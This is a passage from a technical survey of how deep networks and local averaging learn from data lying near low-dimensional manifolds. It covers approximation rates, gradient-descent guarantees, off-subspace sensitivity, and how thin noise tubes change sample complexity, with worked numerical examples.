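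The second experiment compared networks with nearest neighbours and a kernel-weighted average on a union of two balls, one of them with sharp cusps. The data had five coordinates, an intrinsic dimension of 2 or 4, and at most 300 examples. The networks had the lowest error, and Nakada and Imaizumi think this is probably because the set is rough. The experiment cannot show this, because they did not run the same comparison on a smooth set. The target was again a sum of functions of single coordinates, which may suit a network better than a local average.

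For the third experiment they used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and added random noise in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 dimensions. Between 100 and 500 examples, the test error fell roughly like n^(−0.20) without noise and n^(−0.16) with 100-dimensional noise. The decline in the exponent was small and not quite steady (0.17 at 50 dimensions but 0.18 at 75), and they discarded the two worst of ten training runs in each setting. We also can't compare these exponents with the formula, because nobody knows the smoothness s of digit recognition. The experiments therefore support the claim that lower dimension helps, but not the formula's exponent.

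### Fully connected networks and memorisation

The constructions so far use sparse networks, which require choosing which weights are zero. Practitioners usually train fully connected networks, in which a layer of width w has about w² weights. Making a sparse network of width ε^(−d/s) fully connected would raise the number of weights to ε^(−2d/s), and balancing against n would then give a rate of only n^(−s/(s+d)). In 2021, Farrell and co-authors obtained this slower rate for fully connected networks on the cube. For s = 1 in four dimensions, it gives an error of 0.063 at a million examples instead of 0.01.

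*New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) removes this loss with a narrower network. For example, suppose a four-dimensional cube is divided into ten cells along each side. Each cell's bump is the product of four one-dimensional bumps. Tang's network computes the 100 possible products for the first two coordinates and the 100 for the last two, and stores the 10,000 coefficients, one per cell, in the 100-by-100 matrix of weights that connects them. In general, the width is now ε^(−d/(2s)), and its square is the required number of weights. The same idea works in local coordinates on a manifold, where Tang's bound is n^(−2s/(2s+d))·log⁴n for whole-number s.

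Nagler and Langer prove a more general theorem, which covers sets of low Minkowski dimension and allows any division between width and depth as long as their product is about ε^(−d/(2s)), apart from constants and a small correction to the depth. In the example with 10,000 cells the product is 100, so the network could have width 100 and depth 1, or width 10 and depth 10. The deeper network has about 1,000 weights instead of 10,000, because each weight can store several coefficients in its digits, which later layers extract. The extra depth doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, since the bound on log M stays the same.

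Extracting a cell's coefficient requires the cell's address. On a full cube, a simple formula gives each cell a number that serves as its address. But with D = 20, d = 4 and ten cells per side, only about 10^4 of the 10^20 cells intersect the set, and no simple formula numbers just those. Nakada and Imaizumi avoided the problem by giving each occupied cell its own sub-network, which makes the network very wide.

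Nagler and Langer solve it with a memorisation theorem, which shows that a network of width N and depth about L can store the labels of up to N²L² separated points exactly. Here the points represent the occupied cells, and the labels are the coefficients of their polynomials. The network first maps the D coordinates to a single number that keeps the stored points distinguishable. A piecewise linear function then turns this number into two others, whose digits encode the addresses and labels of several stored points in that region. The following layers read these digits, compare each address with that of the input, and return the matching label.

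They also prove that the factor log(1/ε) in the size of the class is unavoidable if one class must work for every set of dimension d. A counting argument makes this plausible. With K cells per side, there are about K^((D−d)·K^d) ways to choose which K^d of the K^D cells are occupied, and the logarithm of this number is (D−d)·K^d·log K, which has an extra factor log K beyond the number of occupied cells. Nagler and Langer show that a class without the factor exists for a single known set.

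Logarithmic factors determine whether a bound is informative at realistic sample sizes. With a million examples, d = 4 and s = 1, the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) equals 0.01, and the last column of this table gives the factor that multiplies it.

| Source | Set containing the data | Network | Logarithmic factor | Value at n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | smooth manifold | sparse | log³n | 2,600 |
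| Nakada and Imaizumi | Minkowski dimension below d | sparse | (1 + log n)² | 220 |
| Tang | smooth manifold | fully connected | log⁴n | 36,000 |
| Nagler and Langer | Minkowski dimension d | fully connected | (log n)^(2s/(2s+d)) | 2.4 |

Only the last of these factors leaves a bound well below 1. Nagler and Langer give another illustration, for a cube with D = 10 and s = 1. A bound with the factor log⁴n rises until n exceeds 10^10, whereas theirs falls from n = 3 onwards.

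### What the constants contain

Even when the logarithmic factor is small, the bound still has a constant factor. Nagler and Langer do not track theirs, but remark that such constants typically grow exponentially with dimension. Nakada and Imaizumi explicitly bound the number of weights by C·ε^(−d/s), where C is polynomial in D. For d = 4 and s = 1, C grows like D^6, so doubling the number of coordinates multiplies it by 64. With D = 20 and every other quantity in the formula set to one, C is about 10^21. The bound for an error of 0.1 is then about 10^25 weights, more than the 10^20 cells of side 0.1 in the entire cube. This is the number the proof requires and indicates little about what a real network needs, but it shows that a guarantee can be unusable even when its constant is polynomial in D.

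The shape of the manifold also matters. In the construction with flat patches, each patch must be smaller than the reach τ, so a manifold of volume V needs about V/τ^d patches. Halving the reach of a four-dimensional manifold multiplies this number by 16. For a fixed manifold, the constant in Chen and colleagues' result depends on D only through log D, but Tang observes that the manifold may itself change with D.

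This hidden dependence is sometimes harmless. If the camera photographs the cup at twice the resolution, D becomes four times as large and the distance between any two photographs roughly doubles. The loop's length and reach both double, so V/τ is unchanged, and the target is half as steep, so the problem is no harder. But if the finer pixels reveal a detailed pattern on the cup, the loop bends more sharply and V/τ grows.

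Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) address how much of this dependence is inherent in the problem. In *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, they prove a lower bound that involves only the manifold's intrinsic geometry, meaning what can be measured without leaving the manifold. The bound applies to Sobolev functions, whose derivatives up to some order k are bounded on average rather than at every point.

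Tan and colleagues measure the size of a function class by its pseudo-dimension, the largest number of points that can each be given a threshold so that functions in the class realise every pattern of values above and below the thresholds. For straight lines in the plane, it is 2, because if one line passes below two outer points and above the one between them, no line can do the reverse. They show that if a class has pseudo-dimension m, and m is large enough, some Sobolev function of norm at most 1 is at least C·(m + log m)^(−k/d) away from every function in the class. An error of ε therefore requires a pseudo-dimension of about ε^(−d/k), which matches the number of weights in the constructions up to logarithmic factors.

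For k = 1, the proof places the up-or-down bumps of the classical lower bound in about V/r^d disjoint balls of radius r. The number of well-separated patterns of bumps is exponential in V/r^d. A class that closely approximates all of these patterns must contain equally many well-separated functions, but a class of pseudo-dimension m can contain only about c^m of them, for a constant c. So m must be at least proportional to r^(−d).

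The constant C for k = 1 depends on d, the volume, a lower limit on the curvature and the norms used, but not on D or the reach. For example, bending a closed loop of wire into a hairpin without stretching it reduces the reach. The lower bound stays the same, but the number of flat patches in the upper bound rises. The two results therefore leave open how much harder a small reach or a large D must make the problem. Tan and colleagues add that their theorem gives a lower bound on prediction error, but this does not follow from the inequality they cite, which is an upper bound on the number of examples that a class of given pseudo-dimension needs.

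### What networks add to nearest neighbours

When s = 1, nearest neighbours reach the same exponent with a simple algorithm and a rule that adapts to d, whereas the network theorems assume an exact minimiser and a network size that depends on s and d. The exponent alone therefore cannot explain why people prefer deep networks.

Unlike the guarantees for plain averages of nearby labels, those for deep networks keep improving as the smoothness s rises above 1. With d = 4 and s = 2, a network's rate is n^(−1/2), which is 0.001 at a million examples, compared with 0.01 for the averages. Local polynomials can also exploit higher smoothness, but a local quadratic in all D coordinates of the photographs has about 11 billion coefficients, compared with three on a one-dimensional tangent line.

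The ability to handle rougher sets is a weaker argument for networks than it first seemed. Nakada and Imaizumi presented this ability as an advantage because earlier results for other methods required a manifold or a condition on the probability in small balls. The dimension in such a condition can exceed the Minkowski dimension. Suppose the inputs lie on a line segment and their density near one end falls to zero like the ninth power of the distance from that end. The probability within a distance r of that end is then proportional to r^10, which gives a dimension of 10, although the segment has dimension 1. But few inputs fall near that end, so errors there hardly affect the average error. The Gaussian kernels of Hamm and Steinwart also handle rougher sets, for any s, so neither smoothness nor roughness separates networks from every older method.

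The advantage is clearer when the target is a composition. Nagler and Langer study targets of the form f = g_ℓ∘…∘g₁, where each component of each g_i is smooth and acts on a set of low dimension. The rate is n^(−2s*/(2s*+d*)) up to a logarithmic factor, where d* is the dimension of that set and s* is the smoothness for the component with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness.

For example, suppose the data have dimension 8 and the target has smoothness 1. The rate for learning the target as a single function is n^(−1/5), or 0.063 at a million examples. Now suppose that the target first computes a few features with smoothness 4, that these features vary in only two dimensions, and that a final function of smoothness 1 acts on them. The ratio of dimension to smoothness is then 2 at both steps, and the rate improves to n^(−1/2), or 0.001. This rate requires both the low dimension of the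 data and the structure of the target.

The proof approximates each stage by a network and connects the networks in sequence. A network's output lies slightly off the set on which the next stage acts, so the next network must also be accurate on a thin layer around that set. Errors can also grow from stage to stage. Even if no stage increases distances, Nagler and Langer's general bound requires every stage of a five-stage target to be 160 times as accurate as the final result. When the largest ratio is 2, this multiplies the number of weights a shallow network needs by about 25,000.

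Some methods cannot exploit such structure. Schmidt-Hieber cites an earlier proof that wavelet thresholding, a classical method that adapts to smoothness, converges much more slowly than deep networks on some compositional targets. He also describes a set of Minkowski dimension D on which the composition argument gives a faster rate than D would suggest.

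## What gradient training does with low-dimensional data

The rates for deep networks in the previous section hold for the empirical risk minimiser. In general nobody can compute it, because the training error is not a convex function of the weights and can have many local minima. Practitioners instead start from random weights and run gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest.

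Proving that gradient descent reaches a small training error does not prove that it learns at the optimal rate. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that networks with more weights than examples can come close to the minimum training error and still fail to achieve that rate. The rate depends on which of the many well-fitting networks gradient descent reaches.

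### Very wide networks with random connections

Kohler and colleagues prove the intrinsic rate for a network that gradient descent actually produces. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Set up a network of L layers whose units apply the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) instead of a ReLU.
2. Prune it before training. Each unit after the first layer keeps its connections to r randomly chosen units of the previous layer, and its other connections stay at zero.
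3. Draw the remaining weights at random, but set the output weights to zero.
4. Run gradient descent. Each step tries a step size of 1/n and halves it until the training error falls by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient (or until the step size reaches a lower limit). Stop when the step sizes add up to 1.

For inputs anywhere in a cube, the expected squared error is at most n^(−2s/(2s+D)) times a power of log n. In the exponent, d replaces D if every input lies within about n^(−1/(2s+d)) of a d-dimensional manifold, again apart from logarithms. This distance is the radius b of the neighbourhoods in local averaging, so the theorem allows off-manifold noise smaller than the finest detail the learner resolves. Earlier theorems for trained networks of this kind gave exponents slightly worse than optimal, and the one for low-dimensional inputs applied only to inputs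 exactly on the manifold.

The proof avoids the valleys by making the network extremely wide. With high probability, the random inner weights then already contain close copies of all the small sub-networks needed to approximate the target. Only the output weights remain to be learned, and the training error is convex in them. Because there are so many copies, each output weight can be tiny, and training stays close to fitting a linear model. The network can therefore benefit from low dimension without learning the manifold during training. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Inputs with Intrinsic Dimension* (2023) studies a target that is itself a network. In that setting, a two-layer network trained by noisy gradient descent does learn the target's features, and it can eventually fit noisy labels without predicting badly.

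Kohler and colleagues require a network far too wide for any computer. With D = 20 and s = 1, the theorem requires r ≥ 1,764 and L ≥ 5, and the width must grow faster than n^(8 × 10^15). For d = 4, the logarithmic factor is (log n)^103, or about 10^117 at a million examples, and the allowed distance from the manifold is about 10^(−25) with constants set to one. The range of the random first-layer weights also depends on s and d, so the learner must know both or choose the range using held-out data.

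Their simulation used 2,000 units per layer and inputs with a single coordinate. With 400 examples and the larger of two noise levels, the algorithm's median squared error over 50 runs was 0.0035, compared with 0.0037 for an ordinary network with three hidden layers and 0.0033 for a smoothing spline, a standard method for one variable. With 100 examples, the errors were 0.0086, 0.0136 and 0.0076, in the same order. The algorithm is usable at ordinary widths, but the experiment can't show whether the error depends on d rather than D, because the inputs have only one coordinate.

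### What a large step size rules out

Gradient descent with a fixed step size η cannot settle at a minimum where the training error curves too sharply. In one dimension, if the curvature is λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and the distance grows. In practice, the largest curvature often rises during training to about 2/η and then stays near that value, which researchers call the edge of stability.

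Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, study two-layer ReLU networks of any width whose largest curvature is at most 2/η. Their bounds hold for all such networks, whether or not training has converged. They start from an earlier result that limits a weighted sum of the sizes of the units' weights in these networks. Units that are active on many examples have large factors in this sum, so their weights must be moderate, but a unit that is active on only one or two examples has a small factor and can have large weights, which allows the network to memorise noisy labels.

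Each ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so memorisation depends on how easily flat boundaries can cut off small groups of examples. Liang and colleagues call this the shatterability of the data. They consider inputs spread evenly over J balls of radius 1, each in its own flat d-dimensional subspace. Within each ball, only the part of a unit's weights along that ball's subspace matters, so the possible cuts depend on d, not on the ambient dimension D. The gap between training error and expected error is at most about J^(4/d)·n^(−1/(2d+4)), up to logarithms and constants that may depend on D.

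For d = 4 this is n^(−1/12), or 0.32 at a million examples with J and the constants set to one. The minimax rate for s = 1 would give 0.01. The two numbers measure different things, since the gap can be small when both errors are large. The theorem also does not guarantee that training reaches a small error. In an experiment with 20 lines in spaces of 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions, the error fell with n at nearly the same rate in all four, which supports the claim that D has little effect.

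It is important that the balls are flat. If all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, a flat boundary can separate any single example from the rest. Liang and colleagues use this to construct a network of at most n units that fits every label exactly, including the noise. Its largest curvature is only about 1 when n is large, while a step size of 0.4 allows curvature up to 5. The construction needs only distinct inputs of length 1, so it also works on a circle, whose intrinsic dimension is 1, and on any low-dimensional data after rescaling each input to length 1. For such data, the curvature condition alone cannot guarantee good predictions.

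Gradient descent does find solutions of this type. With 50 coordinates and label noise of variance 1, the network trained on a sphere ended with an error of 1.02 against the clean target, so it had memorised the noise. On a union of 20 lines, the error was 0.07. The sphere has intrinsic dimension 49, so the comparison changes the dimension as well as the shape. Networks were also trained on 30,000 MNIST images and on 30,000 random Gaussian inputs, with noisy labels from the same function. The network fitted the noise quickly on the Gaussian inputs but resisted it for tens of thousands of steps on the images.

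### Stability of the trained solution

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, study the point where training ends rather than the path to it. They take a local minimum of the squared training error plus a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights θ. They then replace one label with a fresh draw, follow the minimum as it moves, and measure how much the prediction at that input changes. If the label noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the average squared change is at most 4·K/n, where K is roughly the number of directions in weight space in which the data constrain the fit more strongly than the penalty does. They call K the effective dimension, but it differs from Takhanov's.

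The bound on K uses the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, which gives one vector for each input. If the inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold and this vector changes at a bounded rate along it, about ε^(−d) balls of radius ε cover all the vectors. Ignoring constants, K is then at most ε^(−d) + ε²/λ, and the best ε gives a bound of λ^(−d/(d+2)). For λ = 0.001, this is 100 when d = 4 and about 530 when d = 20. The argument also requires the penalty to outweigh a correction for the model's curvature, and this correction is small when the training error is small.

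This result applies to ordinary networks of any depth that are smooth enough at the solution, but it holds the inputs fixed, so it bounds the error for new labels at the same inputs, not at new inputs. Kharel and colleagues also note that gradient-based training may end at solutions that do not fit their description of a minimum.

### Manifolds on which learning stays hard

Some learning problems remain computationally hard even when the intrinsic dimension is low. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) construct smooth curves (d = 1) on which a large class of algorithms needs exponentially many steps to learn networks with one hidden layer.

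The analysis uses the statistical-query model, in which an algorithm gets averages over the data distribution instead of individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within some tolerance. Gradient descent largely fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples.

The curve winds through the unit cube and passes near many of its corners in the order of a Gray code, a list of strings of zeros and ones in which neighbouring strings differ in one place. This order means the curve never has to turn sharply. If its reach stays constant as D grows, the curve passes near roughly 2^D corners, or about 10^30 for D = 100, so a typical point on it looks almost like a random string of zeros and ones. The target is the parity of a hidden subset of the coordinates, meaning whether the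 number of ones among them is odd or even. Different subsets give uncorrelated targets, so almost every query has nearly the same answer whichever subset is correct, and the algorithm can do little better than try the subsets in turn.

The theorem holds even if the reach grows with D, as long as it grows more slowly than D^α for some α < 1/2. The diagonal of the cube has length √D, so an assumption on curvature can help only a little. Kiani and colleagues also prove, under a cryptographic assumption about pseudorandom functions, that the same class of networks is hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, including algorithms that examine individual examples.

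This is consistent with the empirical risk minimiser attaining the intrinsic rate, because the obstacle is finding the best-fitting network. The target network has width proportional to D and hence about D² weights. By the counting argument for network classes, a number of examples polynomial in D is enough for the best-fitting network of this size to predict well. Local averaging avoids the search but needs too many examples. Its rate for a curve is n^(−2/3) when s = 1, but the constant contains the length of the curve, which is exponential in D.

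For fixed d, learning becomes feasible again if a number of samples polynomial in D and 1/ε is enough to put nearly every point on the manifold within ε of a sample. Under standard regularity conditions, a manifold whose volume is at most polynomial in D meets this requirement. So does one with sphere-like curvature, which makes the manifold close up on itself and limits its size. Kiani and colleagues then predict the label of a new input from a nearby sample. This works because the slope of a network with fixed depth, and with width and weights polynomial in D, is at most polynomial in D, so a sufficiently close sample has nearly the same label. The required number of samples is polynomial in D, but its exponent grows with d.

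This proves that the problem is easy, but not that gradient descent solves it. In their experiments, networks trained by gradient descent on 1,000 examples from a ten-dimensional sphere reached a low test error at every D they tried, although the targets came from a family that is hard to learn with Gaussian inputs. On the winding curve, with a reach of 0.5, training succeeded only for small D, even though the network received fresh examples at every step. Real images may fit neither case, because their estimated dimension varies between classes and the volume of their manifold is unknown.

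### Directions that the data leave free

These guarantees, like the earlier rates, cover only inputs from the data distribution. A trained network's output on other inputs depends partly on its random initial weights.

Suppose that all inputs xᵢ lie in a linear subspace, and let u be a direction perpendicular to it. Write J for the training error, W for the matrix of first-layer weights, and δᵢ for the derivative of J with respect to Wxᵢ. Then

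∂J/∂W = Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ, and therefore (∂J/∂W)u = Σᵢ δᵢ(xᵢ·u) = 0.

Gradient descent leaves Wu at its random initial value. This has no effect on the network's output for the data, but a new input x + tu adds the term tWu in the first layer, and the later layers pass it on. For example, suppose one pixel is black, with value zero, in every training photograph of the cup. The weights attached to that pixel stay random, so a bright speck there in a new photograph changes the output in a way that no training example has influenced.

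Low-dimensional data leave many such directions free, meaning perpendicular to all the data, even when the manifold is curved. A thousand photographs span at most 1,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, so at least 149,528 independent directions are free. A direction normal to a curved manifold at one point may not be free. For example, a circle around the origin has a normal direction in its plane at every point, but none of these directions is free because the circle spans the plane.

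He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, checked this on MNIST with a network that classified 98.14% of test images correctly. They altered its first-layer weights in the direction in which the images vary least. The output for an ordinary image stayed the same until they also moved the image in that direction.

He and colleagues then asked how depth affects the variation off the subspace. Their exact results are for linear networks, whose units pass on weighted sums unchanged, so the L layers multiply out to a single weight vector. Let w_x be its part along the subspace and w_y its perpendicular part. With one layer, w_y keeps its initial value. With more layers, the first layer's perpendicular weights still stay fixed, but the later layers change and rescale their effect. They prove that w_y shrinks when w_x starts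 beyond the solution and has to shrink, and grows when w_x starts between zero and the solution.

When the subspace is a line and w_y is much smaller than w_x, w_y changes in proportion to w_x^((L−1)/L) in their equations. If w_x grows from 0.1 to 1 during training, w_y grows by a factor of about 3.2 with two layers and 7.9 with ten. If w_x shrinks from 10 to 1, w_y shrinks by the same factors. Depth therefore damps the off-subspace variation only when the initial weights are larger than the solution requires. For ReLU networks, they bound the variation in terms of the initial free weights and the sizes of the later layers' weights. In experiments, the squared variation grew with the square of the initial free weights, as the bound suggests.

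*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows that a trained network's sensitivity to changes perpendicular to the data subspace rises with the share of free directions, (D − d)/D. As a result, a change that is small compared with the input can alter the predicted class.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this effect of the initial weights disappears if training continues to full convergence. The two results are compatible. With the usual classification losses, the trained weights grow without limit, so the fixed initial part becomes negligible. In regression with squared error, the weights can settle at finite values, and the initial part then does not become negligible. Haldar et al. acknowledge that the initial part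 also matters in practice, because training always stops after finitely many steps.

They find a further cause that remains after training converges. In their model the data form several clusters on flat pieces, and each piece has a small random shift in all D coordinates. The shifts are correlated with the labels, so training gives them weight. The network still classifies ordinary inputs accurately, but the larger D − d is, the smaller the change to an input that can make it misclassify. They suggest that needlessly high image resolution would have this effect. Doubling the resolution of the cup photographs did not make the regression problem harder, but it could make a trained network less stable away from the data.

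### Noise and weight decay as regularisers

If the training inputs have some noise perpendicular to the subspace, training can learn that the label does not depend on the perpendicular directions, because the data now constrain the weights there. He et al. work out how much data this takes. In linear regression on n examples with perpendicular noise of standard deviation σ, the fitted weight on the noise, w_y, is of order 1/(σ√n). This is because the average product of the label and the noise is about σ/√n by chance, and least squares divides it by the noise variance σ². With a million examples, w_y is about 0.01 for σ = 0.1 but about 1 for σ = 0.001.

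Very small noise can therefore produce a larger perpendicular weight than the initial one. This does little harm to predictions for new inputs with the same noise, because the weight times the noise is about 1/√n for any σ. It does affect predictions for inputs that lie further from the subspace than the training data.

Training is also slower when the noise is small. The curvature of the training error in the perpendicular directions is proportional to σ², so w_y takes time proportional to 1/σ² to converge, which is 100 times as long at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 0.1. Computing each gradient on a small random batch of examples may shorten this time, but w_y still converged slowly in the experiments. When σ√n is well below 1, slow convergence can be useful because one can stop training before w_y reaches its large final value. When σ√n is well above 1, the final value is small, and stopping early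 would leave w_y closer to its initial value.

In experiments by He and colleagues, ReLU networks needed more data than linear ones to reduce off-subspace variation. For ReLU networks, the squared variation fell roughly like 1/(σ²·n^β), with β between 0.33 and 0.46, whereas β is 1 for linear networks. At β = 0.4, halving the squared variation takes 5.7 times as much data instead of twice as much. Varying the number of perpendicular directions from one to ten made no clear difference.

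Someone who adds noise on purpose usually doesn't know the subspace, so they must add it in every direction. The noise along the subspace moves the input but leaves its label the same. This acts like a label error of order σ and can add about σ² to the squared error. More noise therefore makes the network more stable off the subspace but less accurate on it. With constants set to one, σ² and 1/(σ²·n^β) are equal when σ² = n^(−β/2). For β = 0.4 and a million examples, both are about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for the intrinsic rate with d = 4 and s = 1.

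Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, works without noise. Each step multiplies the free weights by a number slightly below 1, and because the data have no effect on these weights, they shrink exponentially with the number of steps. Melamed and colleagues prove that the sensitivity to perpendicular changes shrinks at the same rate, and that smaller initial weights also reduce it. But weight decay also acts on the useful weights, and He and colleagues found that both training and test error rose as they strengthened it.

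On a curved manifold, noise in the normal directions has a similar effect if it is smaller than the reach. Every noisy input then has the label of its nearest point on the manifold, so training fits a function that is constant along each normal fibre. Noise larger than the reach can give nearly identical inputs different labels, as it would between the two legs of the hairpin.

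## Thin noise: when data near a manifold still look low-dimensional

A tube of fixed radius r around a manifold has Minkowski dimension D, however small r is. If noisy inputs fill such a tube, the theorems of Nakada and Imaizumi and of Nagler and Langer give only the slow rate n^(−2s/(2s+D)), and theorems for exact manifolds do not apply.

But the Minkowski dimension is a limit as the radius of the covering balls shrinks to zero, and no learner with finitely many examples works at that scale. If a learner averages labels over neighbourhoods of width 0.1, it makes almost no difference whether the inputs lie on a curve or within 0.001 of it.

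### When the noise becomes visible

Suppose the inputs fill the tube evenly, and draw a ball of radius b around one of them. If b is larger than r, the ball holds about n·b^d examples, the same as without noise. If b is smaller than r, the ball reaches only a distance b in each of the D − d normal directions, while the tube reaches r. The ball then holds only a fraction (b/r)^(D−d) of that number, or about

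n·b^d·(b/r)^(D−d) examples.

Consider a generic target, meaning one about which we know only that it has smoothness s in all D coordinates. The squared bias is still about b^(2s), and the variance is one divided by the number of examples in the ball. Setting the two equal gives

squared error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d)) as long as n is below r^(−(2s+d)),

squared error ≈ (r^(D−d)/n)^(2s/(2s+D)) for larger n.

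The two expressions agree at the crossover, where b = r. In the first case, the best radius is n^(−1/(2s+d)), which equals r when n = r^(−(2s+d)). The squared error is then r^(2s). For the same n, r^(D−d)/n = r^(2s+D), so the second expression also equals r^(2s).

In the running example, with D = 20, d = 4 and s = 1, let r = 0.1. The crossover comes at 10^6 examples and a squared error of 0.01. Reducing the squared error to 0.001 requires b = 0.032. Without noise, 10^9 examples are enough for this. In the tube, a ball of this size holds only about 0.32^16, or 10^(−8), times as many examples as it would without noise, so the learner needs about 10^17 examples.

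| Examples | Squared error without noise | Tube with r = 0.1 | Full cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 10^6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 10^9 | 0.001 | 0.0053 | 0.15 |
| 10^12 | 0.0001 | 0.0028 | 0.081 |
| 10^17 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.028 |

Beyond the crossover, halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data, up from eight times before it. This is the same rate as in the full cube. The error in the tube is still smaller than in the cube, but now by a constant factor of about 28.

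Halving r multiplies the sample size at the crossover by 2^(2s+d), which is 64 here. A smoother target also delays the crossover because it allows wider neighbourhoods. With s = 2 and r = 0.1, it comes at 10^8 examples and an error of 0.0001. (For s above 1, the local polynomial must include the normal directions, since the target can slope in those directions too.)

No method can avoid the slowdown for generic targets. The classical lower-bound argument places bumps of width b throughout the tube. Once b is below r, each bump contains as few examples as the balls above, so the same balance gives the same error, up to constants.

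These calculations treat r as the length of the whole displacement, which grows with the number of noisy coordinates. An error of 0.025 in each of 16 normal directions gives a displacement of 0.1. For the photographs of the turning cup, a sensor error of 0.01 in each of the 150,528 numbers gives a displacement of about 3.9. Whether this is thin depends on the size of the loop that the photographs form. Suppose a quarter turn changes a tenth of the numbers by about 0.3 each. The distance between two photographs taken a quarter turn apart is then about 37. If we take that distance as the unit of length, r is roughly 0.1, and with d = 1 and s = 1 the crossover comes at only about 1,000 photographs.

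After that, halving the error for a generic target would take 2^75,265 times as much data, so in practice the error stops falling at about r^(2s). This estimate is too pessimistic for a target that does not depend on the speckle, such as the position of the handle. Wu and Maggioni study such targets with noise in a tube of fixed radius.

### Dimension at a given scale

The crossover suggests treating dimension as a function of scale. The Minkowski dimension is the limit of log N(b)/log(1/b) as b goes to zero. Without the limit, this ratio gives a set's dimension at scale b. The tube in the running example needs about 10^4 balls at b = 0.1, 10^24 at b = 0.01 and 10^44 at b = 0.001, so its dimension at these scales is about 4, 12 and 14.7. It approaches 20 as b goes to zero. An object can change dimension more than once. For example, a long ribbon looks one-dimensional from across a room and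 two-dimensional up close, and is three-dimensional at scales below its thickness.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, use this notion to prove a similar crossover for a problem without labels. They measure how well n sampled points represent the distribution they came from using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For data spread over a d-dimensional manifold with d above 2, the expected distance falls like n^(−1/d).

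They prove that if the data lie within a distance r of a suitable d-dimensional set, this rate still holds until n reaches (3r)^(−d). If the distribution has a density in all D dimensions, the rate must eventually slow to n^(−1/D). The rate changes when neighbouring samples are about as far apart as the tube around the set is wide. The exponent at the crossover is d here, compared with 2s + d in regression, because there is no label noise to average out.

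For d = 4 and r = 0.01, the faster rate holds up to about 1.2 million samples. But the constant in the bound is 67.5, so at that point the bound is about 2, which is larger than the diameter of the data set (at most 1). The bound drops below 1 only after about 21 million samples, and the faster rate lasts that long only if r is below 0.005.

The result for tight clusters is more useful at ordinary sample sizes. If the data lie in m balls of radius Δ, the distance is at most 12·√(m/n) until n reaches m/(2Δ)². For ten clusters of radius 0.01, the bound holds up to 25,000 samples, where it equals 0.24. At scales larger than their radius, the clusters behave like ten separate points, which have dimension zero.

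Weed and Bach also show that the rate can change many times. For almost any schedule on which convergence gradually slows as n grows, they construct a distribution that follows it up to a constant factor. So a rate measured over one range of sample sizes may not hold beyond that range.

### Tubes that shrink as the data grow

For a generic target, the intrinsic rate can hold for all n only if the tube shrinks as n grows. The crossover formula shows how fast it must shrink. If r = n^(−a), the second expression for the error becomes

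n^(−2s(1+a(D−d))/(2s+D)).

As a rises from 0 to 1/(2s+d), the exponent rises linearly from the full-dimensional value 2s/(2s+D) to the intrinsic value 2s/(2s+d). At the upper end, the tube shrinks as fast as the learner's neighbourhoods. In the running example, the exponent rises from 1/11 to 1/3 as a goes from 0 to 1/6. Kohler and colleagues' theorem for networks trained by gradient descent covers the upper end, up to logarithmic factors, with exactly d in the exponent.

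Jiao, Shen and colleagues had earlier bounded the error of the empirical risk minimiser using a random projection, a linear map that compresses the D coordinates to a smaller number, d_δ. For a tolerance δ between 0 and 1, if d_δ is of order d·log(D/δ)/δ², some such map changes the distance between any two points of the manifold by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The network applies this map first, so its later layers only have to approximate a function of d_δ variables. The squared error is at most the product of n^(−2s/(2s+d_δ)), (log n)^8 and a factor polynomial in d_δ.

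Off the manifold, the map can send different inputs to the same point. It discards most directions, so to preserve distances on the manifold it must enlarge what it keeps by a factor of √(D/d_δ). It can therefore stretch a displacement of length r to r·√(D/d_δ). It follows that two inputs in the tube can have the same image even if they are as much as

2r·(1 + √(D/d_δ)/(1 − δ))

apart. The network has to give both the same value, although their targets may differ. To keep this error as small as the approximation error, Jiao, Shen and colleagues require r to be at most about n^(−s/(2s+d_δ)) when the network has its best size.

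This limit becomes stricter as the target's smoothness s increases, whereas the counting argument allows thicker noise for smoother targets. The difference arises because a local polynomial can follow the target's slope in the normal directions, but a network that has merged two inputs must give them the same output.

The dimension d_δ can be much larger than d. For the photographs of the cup, with δ = 1/2 and the constant set to one, it is about 50. That is far below D = 150,528, but the squared error then shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/26), so reaching 0.01 takes 10^52 photographs, compared with 1,000 at the rate for d = 1. For D = 20 and d = 4, the same formula gives 59, more than the number of coordinates, so the projection does not help. The method is useful only if D is very large compared with d.

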